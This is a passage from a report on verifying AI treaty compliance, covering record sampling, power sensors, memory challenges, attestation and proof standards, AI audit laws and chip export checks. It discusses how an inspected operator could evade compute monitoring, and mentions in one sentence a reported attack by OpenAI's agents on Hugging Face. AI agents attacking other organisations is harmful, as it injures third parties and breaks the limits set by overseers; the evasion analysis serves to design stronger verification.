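Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records is false and that inspectors pick *n* of them at random. Each pick is a true record with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them are true with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

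1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. That chance is about the same for a billion records as for a million. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of catching one, and it takes about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

The formula assumes that every check on a false record exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the 95% in the first example falls to 78%. The formula also gives every record equal weight, however much computing it covers. A forbidden training run might use 1% of a data centre's computing but appear in only 0.01% of its records, because each of those records covers a large job. In that case, 300 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding it. Inspectors can correct for this by making each job's chance of being picked proportional to the computing it used.

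The most important assumption is that the records are complete. If an operator labels forbidden training as inference, the records are false and sampling can find them. If the operator leaves the training out, *f* is zero, and inspectors could check every record without finding anything. The 95% figure therefore means little unless taps, sensors or memory challenges show that no records are missing.

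False alarms are another limitation. If one true record in a thousand fails its check because of a fault, a daily audit of 300 records will raise a false alarm on about one day in four. According to another comment on Cankaya's draft, a cheat could hide among such failures and wait for inspectors to start ignoring them. Cankaya says the two sides would need to agree on a procedure for deciding whether each failure was an error or cheating, but he leaves the details open.

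### Power meters and other analogue sensors

Sensors measure a data centre's physical activity, such as its power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors compare the readings with the work the operator has declared. In one version, they count how many hours the chips were active and work out how many of those hours the declared work explains. Baker and colleagues calculate the second number as

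explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

where *utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that the software actually reaches. As an invented example, suppose the meters show that 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the operator declares 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations. At a utilisation of 40%, the declared work explains 6 million chip-hours, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,700 chips unexplained. At 50%, it explains only 4.8 million, and the unexplained part doubles to about 3,300 chips.

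Inspectors would have to estimate utilisation from outside, and it can range from below 1% to around 90%. A high estimate would make an honest operator with mediocre software look suspicious, and a low one could let a skilled operator cheat. This accounting therefore suits agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

Inspectors can also look at patterns of power use for signs of training or inference. According to the Institute for Progress, training tends to produce large, coordinated peaks across many chips, whereas inference can draw less power, and more evenly. The institute says early evidence suggests telling them apart may be trivial when nobody is trying to hide the difference, but it treats deliberate disguise as an open question. Kimpson defeated his own detector by tampering with the recordings used to set its alarm, and his building-level results with Baker and Graham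 came only from a simulation. Nobody has published a test in a working data centre against an operator who adapts to the detector.

Sensors reveal less than taps, which may make them easier for a state to accept. The inspected party still needs to know that the sensors contain no hidden recorders, and the inspector needs to know that no cables bypass them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open design, take apart a random sample of the devices and seal the rest in tamper-evident enclosures. To keep errors small, inspectors might need one sensor for every chip. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so covering the world's AI chips this way would take millions of sensors. Using one sensor per rack would be far cheaper but much less precise.

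### Memory challenges

A chip can't run a model quickly unless the model's weights are in fast memory. Inspectors can check where data is stored by requesting randomly chosen pieces of it and timing the replies. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own main memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Reading from a fast solid-state drive takes about 3,000. A late reply therefore suggests that the data isn't where the operator says it is.

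The same test can show that a machine has no room for a hidden model. Inspectors fill its memory with random data that can't be compressed, then ask for pieces of that data. If the operator has secretly kept 1% of the memory for something else, each request has a 1% chance of landing on missing data, so 300 requests would expose the operator about 95% of the time. Inspectors don't need complete records of past work for this test, but they need to know how much memory the machine has and be sure that it can't use another machine to answer.

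The operator reveals nothing by answering questions about random data. However, the test takes up working time, since filling the fast memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and filling their drives takes hours. The result also applies only to the moment of the test. A machine could load a forbidden model an hour after passing, so inspectors would have to repeat the test or combine it with taps.

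Memory challenges have the least evidence behind them. Amodo has begun experiments with memory wiping. Cankaya knows of nobody who has shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's. SAGE, a research system that tests whether data is on a GPU, timed the replies from an Intel SGX enclave on the same server. A treaty that copied this arrangement would again depend on a chip maker's security. Other unanswered questions include what an operator could hide in storage that inspectors can't fully erase.

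### Which parts already have a market

Some inspection equipment does have buyers. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, because European law requires timestamped records. About 100 American telecommunications providers use a probe from the company Subsentio for lawful wiretaps. Garland Technology's *Is AI Infrastructure Developing a Dangerous Blind Spot?* (2026) is a vendor's advertising, but it shows that taps and one-way links for AI data centres are on sale.

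Some of this demand comes from regulation and can disappear with it. A US government rule required federal agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep 72 hours of full network traffic. In May 2026 the government replaced it with a more flexible rule based on risk.

Data centres also buy power meters, to bill tenants and avoid overloading circuits, and security cameras are standard. Customers who doubt which model they were given could plausibly form a market for recomputation. Someone who pays for a large open model could re-run a few hundred answers on a separate copy to see whether the provider had substituted a cheaper one. For a closed model, an auditor with access to the weights would have to do this. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that developers may also want proof of which model is running, to guard against tampering by their own staff.

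| Tool | Commercial use | What a treaty would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Records for exchanges, wiretaps and network security | Assurance that the owner hasn't sent traffic around the tap |
| Power meters | Billing and protecting circuits | Detection of work that the operator has disguised |
| Recomputation | Checking which model gave an answer | A complete record, and computers that both sides accept |
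| Memory challenges | No established use in AI data centres | Nearly all of the development |

Commercial buyers can usually trust someone whom a treaty partner can't. A stock exchange owns its network taps and has little reason to lay a second cable around them. An operator who wants to know how busy its chips are can read the chips' own counters and doesn't need an outside sensor. People who write their own code don't need to search it for tricks meant to fool them. Several computer security experts told Baker and colleagues that the threats they usually study differ from those under a treaty, where all these parties may work together against the inspector.

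Commercial network taps, like chips' signing keys, are not held in joint custody. Each tap has one owner, who holds its keys and installs its updates, whereas a treaty would need a device that neither rival can change alone.

Customers also don't pay for proof that a record covers everything. An exchange wants a network tap that doesn't lose packets when the network is busy, which is a narrower kind of completeness. The customer who re-runs 300 answers cares only about those answers, and not about what the provider's other chips are doing, which is the main question for a ban on training.

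The missing equipment might be affordable to manufacture. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs at $30,000 each has $300 million worth of chips, in about 140 racks if each holds 72 GPUs. Cankaya's ideal limit of 1% would allow about $21,000 per rack for taps, meters and everything else, and his upper limit of 10% would allow ten times as much. Commercial prices for the basic parts help keep manufacturing costs down. But somebody must first pay to design the equipment, run trials and try to break it, and there is no existing group of customers to share that cost.

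### A very small field

Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, there was little or no work on most of the specific research challenges they listed. Many researchers worked on related subjects such as hardware security, but mostly to solve problems for buyers concerned about other threats. The prototypes for recomputation and power monitoring show some progress since then.

The Institute for Progress's August 2026 estimate of barely 50 people worldwide includes those working on secure chips and cryptographic proofs, so fewer than 50 work on inspection. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop in May, but it also covered confidential computing, proofs and formal verification, and many attendees may work mainly on something else.

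More people could join this work from existing industries. Engineers who build taps for stock exchanges know how to copy high-speed network traffic without disturbing it, and hardware security specialists know how to attack a sealed device. They would still need equipment to practise on. The Institute for Progress calls access to advanced AI hardware a major bottleneck, since one current server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. Companies that rent out these racks have little reason to let outside researchers cut into the cables.

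## Attestation and proof standards as shared infrastructure

Two states that exchange evidence about their data centres need to interpret it the same way. A technical standard can specify the layout of a signed report or the steps for checking it. Writing and testing a standard takes years, but afterwards anyone can use it at little cost, so standards are an obvious candidate for public or philanthropic money. Most existing standards were written for other purposes, such as keeping insecure devices off company networks, protecting data in the cloud and proving someone's age online.

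### One attestation from start to finish

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols, has published a common vocabulary for attestation as RFC 9334. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide the work into roles that different organisations can fill. In the imagined treaty, one report would pass through them as follows:

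1. The *attester* is a server in the inspected party's data centre. Each layer of its software measures the next one before starting it. The server signs the measurements, which then count as *evidence*. If it contains eight GPUs, each produces its own evidence and one component sends the whole set.
2. The *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values*, such as the hashes that approved firmware should produce. (It has no connection with the verifier of a zero-knowledge proof.) It also needs an *endorsement*, usually a manufacturer's certificate that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
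3. The verifier issues an *attestation result*, for example that the server runs only approved software.
4. The *relying party* decides what to do with the result. A hospital would release the key to its records. An inspecting state would accept the server as compliant or demand an explanation.

| Role | Hospital renting a GPU | Imagined treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The cloud company's server | The inspected party's server |
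| Endorser | The chip makers | The chip makers, or a joint body that registers individual chips |
| Source of reference values | Mostly the chip makers | The chip makers for firmware, both states for software and models |
| Verifier | The hospital or a service it trusts | The inspecting party or a joint body |
| Relying party | The hospital | The inspecting party |

An inspecting state could therefore write the rules for judging the evidence and act as verifier and relying party on its own computers, without any new hardware. Endorsement is harder to take over because the manufacturer installs the keys. Birkholz and colleagues describe a partial workaround, in which a device owner runs an endorser that vouches only for that owner's devices. A joint body could do the same for servers that both states had examined on arrival. Like any register of chips, this would not help if the manufacturer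 had kept copies of the keys.

The states would also have to decide who sees the evidence, which may reveal details of the inspected party's systems. In what RFC 9334 calls the *passport model*, the server sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a result that it can show to others. If a joint body were the verifier, it could read the evidence while the inspecting state saw only the result. In the *background-check model*, the relying party (here, the inspecting state) receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, so that state could read it. The passport model protects secrets better, but if the joint body's computers failed, no server in either country could get a new result.

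### Which body fixes what

| Body | What it fixes | Use under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Roles in attestation and formats for signed claims | One program could read reports from several makers |
| Trusted Computing Group | Security chips and ways to derive a device's identity | Showing which device signed |
| DMTF | Messages that ask a component for its identity and measurements | Letting a server check its own GPUs |
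| PCI-SIG | Protected links between processors and devices, including TDISP | Bringing GPUs and network cards inside the protected area |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Shared definitions among vendors | Common terms for what a product protects against |
| Caliptra project | An open design for the part of a chip that measures and signs | A design that both states can read |

RFC 9334 is an informational document and does not specify what attestation claims must contain. The IETF's format for endorsements and reference values was still a draft in March 2026, according to its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Until makers share such a format, a joint body may need separate software for each maker's values.

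Caliptra comes closest to the inspectable security hardware that Baker and colleagues want. It is an open design for a *root of trust*, the part of a chip that holds the chip's identity and takes the first measurements. According to RISC-V International's *CHIPS Alliance Welcomes the Caliptra Open Source Root of Trust Project* (2022), AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and it joined the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, in December 2022. The design is intended for devices including data-centre processors, GPUs and storage drives, and anyone can use the hardware design and firmware. However, the chip's manufacturer would still build in the root of trust.

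Version 2.1 also lets a device's owner endorse the code the device runs, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2025). Under a treaty, the owner would be the inspected party, so the two states would have to hold that power jointly.

The four founding companies control the design. Anyone can contribute and attend meetings, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that the founders form the technical committee, which decides major questions by a three-quarters vote. A funder could therefore pay engineers to work on a feature for treaties, but three of the four companies would have to agree to include it.

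All four are American, so a Chinese inspecting party could read the design but would have no vote on it. The IETF is more neutral because anyone can take part in its work. It met in Shenzhen in March 2026, according to the title slide of *libZK*, a talk given there by Frigo, shelat and colleagues (2026). Meeting in China makes it easier for Chinese engineers to take part, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept reports in the IETF's formats.

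### How far standards for proofs have got

Formal standards for zero-knowledge proofs are less advanced than those for attestation. ISO/IEC (2026) published an international standard on the subject in February, but it gives guidelines for using proofs to avoid disclosing personal data. States need an exact description of a proof system, so that each can write its own checking program and get the same result for every proof.

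ZKProof, a community initiative that began in 2018, has worked towards such descriptions. It has groups for several components of a proof, including the *Fiat-Shamir transformation*. The transformation replaces the random challenges in a protocol such as sumcheck with hashes of everything the prover has sent so far, so the prover can complete the proof alone and anyone can check it later. If two programs hash the messages differently, they will disagree about which proofs are valid. If a program leaves a message out of the hash, a dishonest prover may be able to change that message afterwards and forge a proof.

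ZKProof decides for itself when to call a specification a standard. It says the documents its working groups produced from 2019 to 2021 never went through a formal standardisation process. It recruits volunteers for much of its work, and sponsors paid for its May 2026 workshop in Rome, which had 42 accepted papers.

The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart, is also working on two documents, one on the Fiat-Shamir transformation and one on simple proofs, such as proof that someone knows a private key. Both were still drafts in June 2026, according to the IRTF's *Crypto Forum (cfrg) Internet Drafts*.

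A more complete proof system, Google's Longfellow, has reached the same group. Frigo and shelat (2026) published a new draft, *Longfellow ZK*, in July after an earlier version expired. Like Sable, Longfellow combines sumcheck with hashes and error-correcting codes, but its progress is due to digital identity. Frigo and colleagues say the European Union plans to include it as an experimental feature in its age-check specifications. They also say it performs best on circuits of 10,000 to 50 million gates, where a gate is one small step of a calculation. The Qwen example needs at least 130 trillion multiplications, about 2.6 million times the upper end of that range. A Longfellow standard could cover shared components such as message hashing, but AI provers would need their own standard for most of the rest.

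The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with ZKProof from 2019 to 2024. Its current work on zero-knowledge proofs is part of a call for *threshold schemes*, which split a secret key among several parties so that none of them holds all of it. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) also invites zero-knowledge proofs, mainly of facts about keys and signatures. The call collects specifications, open-source code and test results for public review. NIST expects to publish a first report on the submissions in about 2027, which may recommend further work but will not be a standard.

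Five of the 60 proposals that NIST lists from the preview rounds include zero-knowledge proofs. Teams were due to submit full packages by October 19, 2026, but NIST had still not confirmed a deadline in mid-November. Regenscheid had already postponed a workshop and the first deadline in October 2025 because Congress had not passed the department's annual funding (*MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups*, 2025).

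The rest of NIST's call, which includes threshold signatures, may be more useful to a treaty than the part on proofs. Two states could use a threshold signature to approve reference values or attestation results, and both would have to take part in signing. NIST wants these signatures to be verifiable in the same way as ordinary ones, so existing software could check them.

### What AI verification would have to add

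A treaty on AI would need standard descriptions of what it regulates, including at least a model, a training run and an amount of computing. None of these projects provides them. RFC 9334 covers claims in general, and the work on proofs mostly concerns keys, identity documents and blockchain programs.

A hash of a model's weight file doesn't reliably identify the model. The same weights produce a different hash if someone saves them in another order or file format, so an unaltered copy could fail the check. A changed model could also pass, because an operator could leave the approved file alone and load a small add-on with it, such as a low-rank adapter. A standard would have to specify the order and format of the weights and list everything else that affects the model's answers, including add-ons, lookup tables and settings.

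A training run needs a clear beginning and end. If a treaty capped the computing for each run, a developer could stop just below the cap, save the weights and call the continuation a new run. Records could prevent this by including a commitment to the starting weights, which would connect each run to the one before.

Even the total amount of computing depends on which operations are counted. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. To save memory, developers often repeat the forward pass instead of storing its results, which adds two more. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, the total is 6 × 10²⁴ operations without the repetition and 8 × 10²⁴ with it, though the finished model is essentially the same. Under a cap of 7 × 10²⁴, a run that used the repetition would be legal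 only if the repeated operations were not counted.

The two states would also need reference values that both accept. For open-source software, each state could compile the code itself and check that the hashes match. For closed firmware, they would have to rely on the manufacturer's values. Every security update changes the values. While a joint body examined an update, the data centre would have to run either firmware with a known flaw or firmware that the rival had not approved.

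A treaty's test programme would need to add attempts at forgery and physical attacks to tests of conformity to a standard, which would not show whether a product can resist a state. A typical conformity test gives the product correct inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Proving software could pass every such test and still contain a bug like the one in OpenVM's library, which only a dishonest prover would exploit.

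At least one vendor, the confidential computing company OPAQUE, has announced an "open standard" for verifiable AI. The standard covers records of what AI systems do, and OPAQUE based a new product on it, according to a press release that Zawya (2026) published in June. The release names Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as a founding partner and says others will follow. OPAQUE had bought technology from the institute earlier that year, so the two already had a commercial relationship. The release offers no evidence on whether competitors may use the standard's text, whether another company has built a working version from it, or who can change it, so buyers should check these points.

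### Whether a small grant can change what companies build

The Ethereum Foundation's work on zkVMs is the best-documented test of this. In July 2025, it proposed common targets for speed and security (Ethereum Foundation, 2025). It then began to standardise how programs communicate with zkVMs, so that software written for one could run on another. It had accepted three such standards by March 2026, according to *L1-zkEVM breakout #02, March 11, 2026* (2026), and ten by August.

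In April, a contributor to Succinct's prover proposed code to support the Ethereum Foundation's interface, according to a copy of the project's page (tamirhemo (2026), in *feat(zkevm): SP1 platform for ZKEVM guests (eth-act zkvm-standards)*). The foundation also tests whether zkVMs follow the rules of the processor they imitate. At the start of November, its *Track Progress* page listed three systems, OpenVM, ZisK and LambdaVM, each of which had passed all 72 tests. Only compliant systems appear on the list, so the perfect scores don't show how many others fail, but the list gives developers a specific target and public recognition for reaching it.

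This work needed few people. According to *L1-zkEVM breakout #07, August 12, 2026* (2026), the person in charge of the interface standards announced that he was leaving at the end of the month, and a colleague who already reported on compliance testing and formal verification took over. A grant for one more editor could help such a project a great deal, and the loss of an editor could set it back.

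Unlike most grant-makers, however, the foundation leads the development of Ethereum, the network on which these companies hope their provers will run, so they had a business reason to follow its requirements. Caliptra may have benefited from similar pressure. After the 2022 announcement, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in the chips they buy for their data centres. The forecast was based on conversations with a few engineers, but it suggests that buyers' orders mattered more than the price of writing the specification.

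Nonprofits can also help when a large company already wants a standard. The Internet Security Research Group, which runs the free web certificate service Let's Encrypt, has written a second implementation of Longfellow that is bit-for-bit compatible with Google's. Writing a second implementation can expose unclear parts of a specification, and it gives users an alternative if the original developer stops maintaining its code.

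A small grant for an AI verification standard is most likely to change products where a developer already has a reason to adopt the standard. Proof of which model is running meets this condition, since Anthropic has already built a prototype. A funder could pay for an editor, a common format for identifying models, a set of genuine and forged test examples, and a second implementation. The same grant would probably have little effect on who controls a GPU's signing keys, since Nvidia has no such reason to share them.

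## Regulation and customer assurance as a market for verifiable AI claims

A company that would otherwise ignore a verification standard might adopt it if a law or a large customer demanded the evidence. Illinois, California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on how AI developers manage risk, and more may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". But auditors can do much of their work with documents and interviews, so a law creates a market for proofs or attestation only if it requires evidence that those methods can't provide.

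### What an auditor in Illinois will check

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. From 2028 the requirement will apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

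Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework, followed it and reported on its models as required. The auditor follows generally accepted auditing standards and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit rules don't require a cryptographic proof or a report signed by a chip.

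The company must show the auditor everything the audit reasonably requires, but it can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and take no notes or copies. Such rules can work because the company chooses its auditor and both are subject to the same courts. An inspector from a rival state, by contrast, would report to a government that wants to learn whatever the inspector remembers.

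If a developer claims that the model it released is the one it tested, the auditor can compare the hash in the test report with the hash in the deployment records and question the engineers. The developer could forge the records, but several employees would have to keep quiet, and the Act protects whistleblowers, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An ordinary audit can therefore give fair confidence at low cost. Fines alone are unlikely to make a developer buy stronger evidence, because the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

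The Act also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This lets software read the summaries but not check whether they are true.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably creates little demand for proof of training compute, because only companies above it have to hire an auditor. If a company says it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, no auditor routinely checks. A developer near the threshold could still face a dispute about which side it is on, since later fine-tuning counts as well as the original run. The state's attorney general could investigate, but would probably start with cloud bills and staff testimony.

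### Why the other laws also accept documents

California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither creates a new duty to undergo an audit. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state only to write and publish its procedures and criteria by January 2028. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says instead that the state must certify these organisations by then. The final text also makes clear that no developer has to hire one of them.

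Under SB 813, a developer might still hire an auditor because a court can take the audit into account if someone sues over harm from the model. Auditors must describe the technologies they plan to use when they apply, so they could propose attestation or zero-knowledge proofs. The state must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these members could argue for such evidence. SB 813 could therefore create demand for technical verification, but it has not yet led to orders.

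The other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier version, which covered only audits that another state law required.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as sharing a template with the California and Illinois frontier AI laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

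The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computing they used for training, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer supplies the figure in both cases. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, for example through an API, the connection that customers' software uses. Proof that the API runs the same model that the public gets would then be useful, but the Act doesn't require it.

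The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee it all. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can decide with its auditor what counts as evidence.

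| Measure | What developers have to provide | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, risk evaluations and incident reports | The Commission can evaluate models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports | Yearly independent audit |
| California SB 813 | Nothing | Voluntary audits by designated organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing (auditors have to register) | None of its own |
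| New York RAISE Act | Risk disclosures and incident reports | No independent audit |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and board oversight, voluntarily | External auditor or evaluator |

Documents and ordinary audits satisfy every measure in the table, so accounting firms may get the first business from the accord. One of them, EY, had published advice for company directors by early November, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

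The rules could still become stricter. The accord's signatories plan to meet to set common standards, and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In July, Representative Lori Trahan and others introduced a bipartisan bill in Congress, which MLex mentions in connection with future audit rules. If Congress passed an audit law at least as strict as Illinois's rules, Illinois could let developers follow the federal law instead. The federal law would then determine how much evidence those developers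 must produce.

### Chip exports and the G42 pilot

Export rules create a stronger demand for technical evidence. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to keep them out of China. A sales contract can't show whether the buyer later resold the chips or rented them to someone else, and American investigators can't easily search a data centre abroad.

In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced that it intended to build an assurance framework for the American chips in its data centres. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described the framework to Congress as a voluntary pilot that would use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications" to assure American policymakers that nobody was using the chips improperly. Helberg gave few technical details.

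G42 has a good reason to pay for assurance because it needs American permission to buy the chips. An order of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each (invented figures) would be worth $3 billion. Assurance at 1% of that would cost $30 million, which is cheap if the alternative is losing the order.

A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of three milliseconds means the chip is at most about 300 kilometres away. If a chip that should be in Abu Dhabi were in Beijing, roughly 6,000 kilometres away, a computer in Abu Dhabi would wait at least 60 milliseconds for the reply. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. But someone who extracted the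 chip's key could use it to sign replies on a computer in Abu Dhabi while using the chip elsewhere.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to include location verification before they can be exported. Such a requirement would give chip makers a reason to build the feature into all their products, including those for buyers who don't want it. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress was still urging Congress and the Commerce Department to close gaps in the controls on AI chips.

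Location checks would help a treaty by showing whether registered chips had left a declared data centre, but they would not show what the chips were doing there. Export checks also provide evidence only to the United States, so they do not require Chinese inspectors to trust American chips.

### A precedent in digital identity

Rules requiring age checks, for example, helped bring zero-knowledge proofs into ordinary products. A website that must keep children out could ask visitors for a copy of their identity card, but it would then learn their names and birth dates. With a digital wallet, a government office signs a credential, and the visitor's phone passes on only the signature and the statement that the holder is over 18. But the signature is a unique number, so two websites could compare signatures and recognise the same visitor. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the phone has a validly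 signed credential without revealing the signature.

The EU's 2024 digital identity regulation requires member states to offer wallets and calls for techniques that prevent others from linking a person's separate uses of the wallet. Its preamble gives zero-knowledge proofs as an example. Google added such proofs to its wallet in 2025 and released the code behind them, Longfellow, that July. Google offers its wallet outside Europe too, so the regulation probably wasn't its only reason for adding the proofs.

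A wallet company can't meet the requirement to hide a visitor's identity by filing a report, because the website either learns who the visitor is or doesn't. An AI law could have a similar effect if it required developers to show customers that an answer came from a tested model while keeping the weights secret. None of the laws in the table requires this.

Even when a rule is well written, companies may choose the cheapest technique that satisfies it. The EU's age-check app, for example, can avoid repeating a signature without a zero-knowledge proof by giving a phone a batch of credentials and using each one only once. Companies would have a stronger reason to look for a substitute under an AI law, because proofs cost far more for a language model than for an identity card.

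### What developers buy for themselves

AI developers also have reason to know which model produced an answer, since a hacker or a dishonest employee might replace the weights or alter the output. Anthropic included provable inference in a group of security projects meant for a time when "the world's best-resourced attackers" may target the company. It set a deadline of September 2026.

In October Anthropic announced a prototype, running on its production inference, that checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which had already helped it catch one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic changed the project's name from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it had concluded that several methods could give it the assurance it wanted and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

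Usually, the server signs each output with a secret key, and receiving systems reject anything without a valid signature. This adds very little overhead and reveals any change to the text along the way. But whoever controls the key can sign any text, including text from a different model. A company that wants protection from a few insiders can keep the key away from them. Under a treaty, the party that might cheat is the one being inspected, and it would control the key.

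Customers may also accept weaker evidence than a treaty needs. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that test results may no longer be valid for a modified model, so a bank that has spent months testing a model wants to know if its supplier changes it. A contract and a signed version label give the bank a record to take to court. If the bank spends $1 million a year on the model's answers, proving one answer in a thousand at today's overhead of about 90 times would add roughly $90,000 in computing costs. The bank might pay that for a model that approves large loans, but probably not for one that drafts emails.

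### Who pays for outside evaluation

Confidential evaluation could also generate revenue, but evaluators have little to spend. According to the article from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the research organisation METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Both the Illinois law and SB 813 let the audited company pay its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers will therefore have much influence over which confidential tools the market supports.

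In September Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic says its evaluators will get deeper access to models and internal information than outsiders usually have. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such access, including who should fund the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

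Embedded evaluators could reduce the demand for proofs. Someone who works in the building can talk to staff and notice a project missing from the records, which a proof of declared work can't reveal. Embedding evaluators may also be cheaper within one country. But evaluators who want to test a model's weights directly, or to use secret test questions, would give developers a new reason to buy confidential computing.

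### Which claims would find a buyer

Verifiable claims about model identity have the widest range of likely buyers, including developers, their customers and evaluators. These buyers would pay for reliable records and signatures, and some might pay for attestation or occasional proofs. Claims about location have fewer buyers, but those buyers have more at stake because a government can deny them chips entirely.

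Proof of total training compute has no obvious domestic buyer. Illinois and the EU use compute to decide which rules apply, and a company already above the threshold gains nothing by proving its exact total. Demand could appear if a government limited how fast companies may train new models. Anthropic plans to publish proposals on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it decided against them. Even under such a limit, a national regulator could demand records and send inspectors, so documents might again be enough.

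Evidence that a data centre is doing no hidden work has no obvious customers either. The nearest commercial demand comes from developers who want to monitor their own staff and AI systems. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. An inspecting party would want much the same records but would also need to know that the company had not left out a secret project that its leaders had approved.

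To create a buyer for that evidence, the Institute for Progress has suggested that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

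## Whether public money adds to private investment or replaces it

A programme to build a verifiable data centre would pay for research at companies that also fund their own. If those companies cut their own spending in response, the programme adds less research than it pays for. Economists call this *crowding out* and have studied it for decades in fields such as defence, energy and medicine. AI verification is too small and too new for a similar study, so a funder has to judge which of the older results apply.

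### How a grant changes what a company spends

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) starts from a model in which a company ranks possible research projects by expected return and pays for them in that order until the next one would earn less than the money costs. Suppose a chip maker can raise money at 10% a year and has four projects of equal size, with expected returns of 30%, 20%, 12% and 8%. It leaves out only the 8% project. If a funder pays for the 20% project, the company saves its own money, but the 8% project is still not worth doing, so the amount of research stays the same. If the funder pays for the 8% project, the company does four projects rather than three.

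But if a company is short of cash and could afford only the 30% project, a grant for the 20% project would add to its research.

The funder therefore has to find out what the company would have done without the grant. Anthropic had already set a deadline for its prototype of provable inference, so a grant for that prototype would probably have replaced the company's own money. A grant to maintain FlashProve would probably add to private investment, because Anthropic doesn't maintain it. Officials may still prefer to fund the prototype because it is the safer project. David and colleagues warn that agencies under pressure to show high success rates tend to favour research with high private returns, which companies have the most reason to fund on their own.

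A grant can also reduce research elsewhere. If few people can do the work, the money may raise their pay without producing much more research, and other employers will have to match the raise. Rivals may also drop their own projects if they expect a subsidised competitor to reach the market first or the funder to give the results away. For example, a startup might decide not to build a prover for AI models if a free one is available.

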